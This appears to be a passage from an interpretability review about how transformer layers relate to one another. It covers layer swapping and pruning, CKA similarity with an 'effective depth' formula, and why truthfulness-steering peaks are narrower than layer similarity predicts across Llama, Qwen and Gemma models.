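If two neighbouring layers add updates f and g to the residual stream h, running them in either order gives approximately h + f(h) + g(h), as long as the updates are small compared with h. If a model tolerates the swap, this suggests that neighbouring layers don't depend much on each other's immediate output. It doesn't show that they do the same thing, or that either is unnecessary. Swapping early layers does more damage, partly because the residual stream's norm is still small there, so each update changes it a lot.

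Gahtan and colleagues summarise two further results. Csordás and colleagues (2025) measured the size of each layer's update in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 and found that layers in the second half contribute far less than those in the first. In pruning studies, researchers removed 25 to 50% of a model's layers with little loss in performance. If later layers mostly make small adjustments, a vector added at 60% of the depth undergoes less processing than the number of remaining layers suggests. This could help explain why truthfulness steering peaks before the halfway point.

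The pruning evidence fits less well with a workspace that extends to 92%. However, pruning studies usually measure average performance, and most words in ordinary text are easy to predict. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest lens directions from a band of layers, Claude's predictions on ordinary text changed much less than its performance on multi-step questions, which fell to near zero under the heaviest version of the intervention. So a layer can seem dispensable on average and still matter for the behaviour a researcher wants to study.

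### How wide a peak should be

Gahtan and colleagues measured how similar a model's layers are to one another, using 10,000 text passages and 16 models. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among the passages at two layers. It is 1 if one layer's activations are a rotated and rescaled copy of the other's. The average between adjacent layers ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. They combine the similarities at every distance into one number, the effective depth:

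D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k))

where L is the number of layers and ρ(k) is the average similarity between layers k apart. D equals L if the layers are unrelated and 1 if they are all alike. It was between 1.08 and 2.30 in every model, including one with 64 layers.

Gahtan and colleagues show that a low D doesn't mean most layers do nothing. Suppose every layer adds an update of the same size that is unrelated to all earlier ones. Layers i and j, with i < j, then share their first i updates, so their similarity is i/j, which is 15/16, or 0.94, for layers 15 and 16. Even though the updates are all unrelated, D is 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2. Models with random weights also have D values in the same low range as trained models.

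The formula gives a rough width for a peak if an effect depended only on the overall content of the residual stream. Similarity to layer p stays above one half from layer p/2 to layer 2p. Gahtan and colleagues tested versions of the three models in Sadeghi and Becker's sweep, so we can compare this range with the truthfulness peaks.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
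| Measured similarity of adjacent layers | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Similarity expected from unrelated updates | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Layer where truthfulness steering peaked | 10 | 14 | 21 |
| Layers at least half similar to it, with unrelated updates | 5 to 20 | 7 to 28 | 11 to 42 |
| Estimated width of the steering peak at half height | 8 layers | 6 layers | 9 layers |

On this basis, effects should spread over 15 to 31 layers. Probe scores roughly fit this, as they hardly changed over the upper five eighths of each model. The steering peaks are only about a third to a half as wide, and Qwen has the most similar neighbouring layers but the narrowest peak. Similarity between layers therefore can't explain how quickly steering fades. More likely, the concept's own direction changes faster than the stream as a whole, or the layers that read it are concentrated in a short range.

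CKA would not detect either of these. It ignores rotations, so two layers can have a similarity close to 1 even though a steering vector from one points the wrong way in the other. It also ignores sign, so the correlated updates that Gahtan and colleagues report are compatible with the partly opposing updates that Patrawala and colleagues found.

In a probing sweep, a spike one layer wide is probably noise, because neighbouring layers contain almost the same information. In a steering or patching sweep, such a spike could be real, since a single attention layer may be the last to read the edited token, so the test is worth repeating before dismissing the result.

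### Different ranges called the middle

The studies use "middle" for ranges that overlap but differ a lot in width.

| Evidence | Models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace content, by the Jacobian lens | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38 to 92% |
| Shared subspace of frequently active SAE features | Gemma 2 2B | 38 to 85% |
| Weak semantic scores near the entropy minimum | Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models | 40 to 60% |
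| Peak of truthfulness steering | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B | 31 to 44% |

The lens, the SAE features and the layer deletions together give good evidence that the first and last few layers differ from the rest, since the three methods have different weaknesses. A transition at around a third of the depth is plausible, but the best evidence for it comes from mixed country names in one model and a loosely defined boundary in another. It is too early to expect the transition at 38% in a new model.

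The layers between the two ends do not seem to form one uniform stage. Semantic scores dip and recover within this range, and intermediate results in arithmetic appear one after another at different layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that the attention heads that best copy lens vectors between tokens are concentrated in the first half of the workspace.

The workspace range is also little help in choosing where to intervene. It covers more than half of the model, so a peak placed at random would fall inside it more often than not. Some peaks fall outside it, and a sweep restricted to the range would miss them. Truthfulness steering in Llama-3.1-8B peaked at 31% of the depth, and detection of injected concepts peaked in the first third of both Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B.
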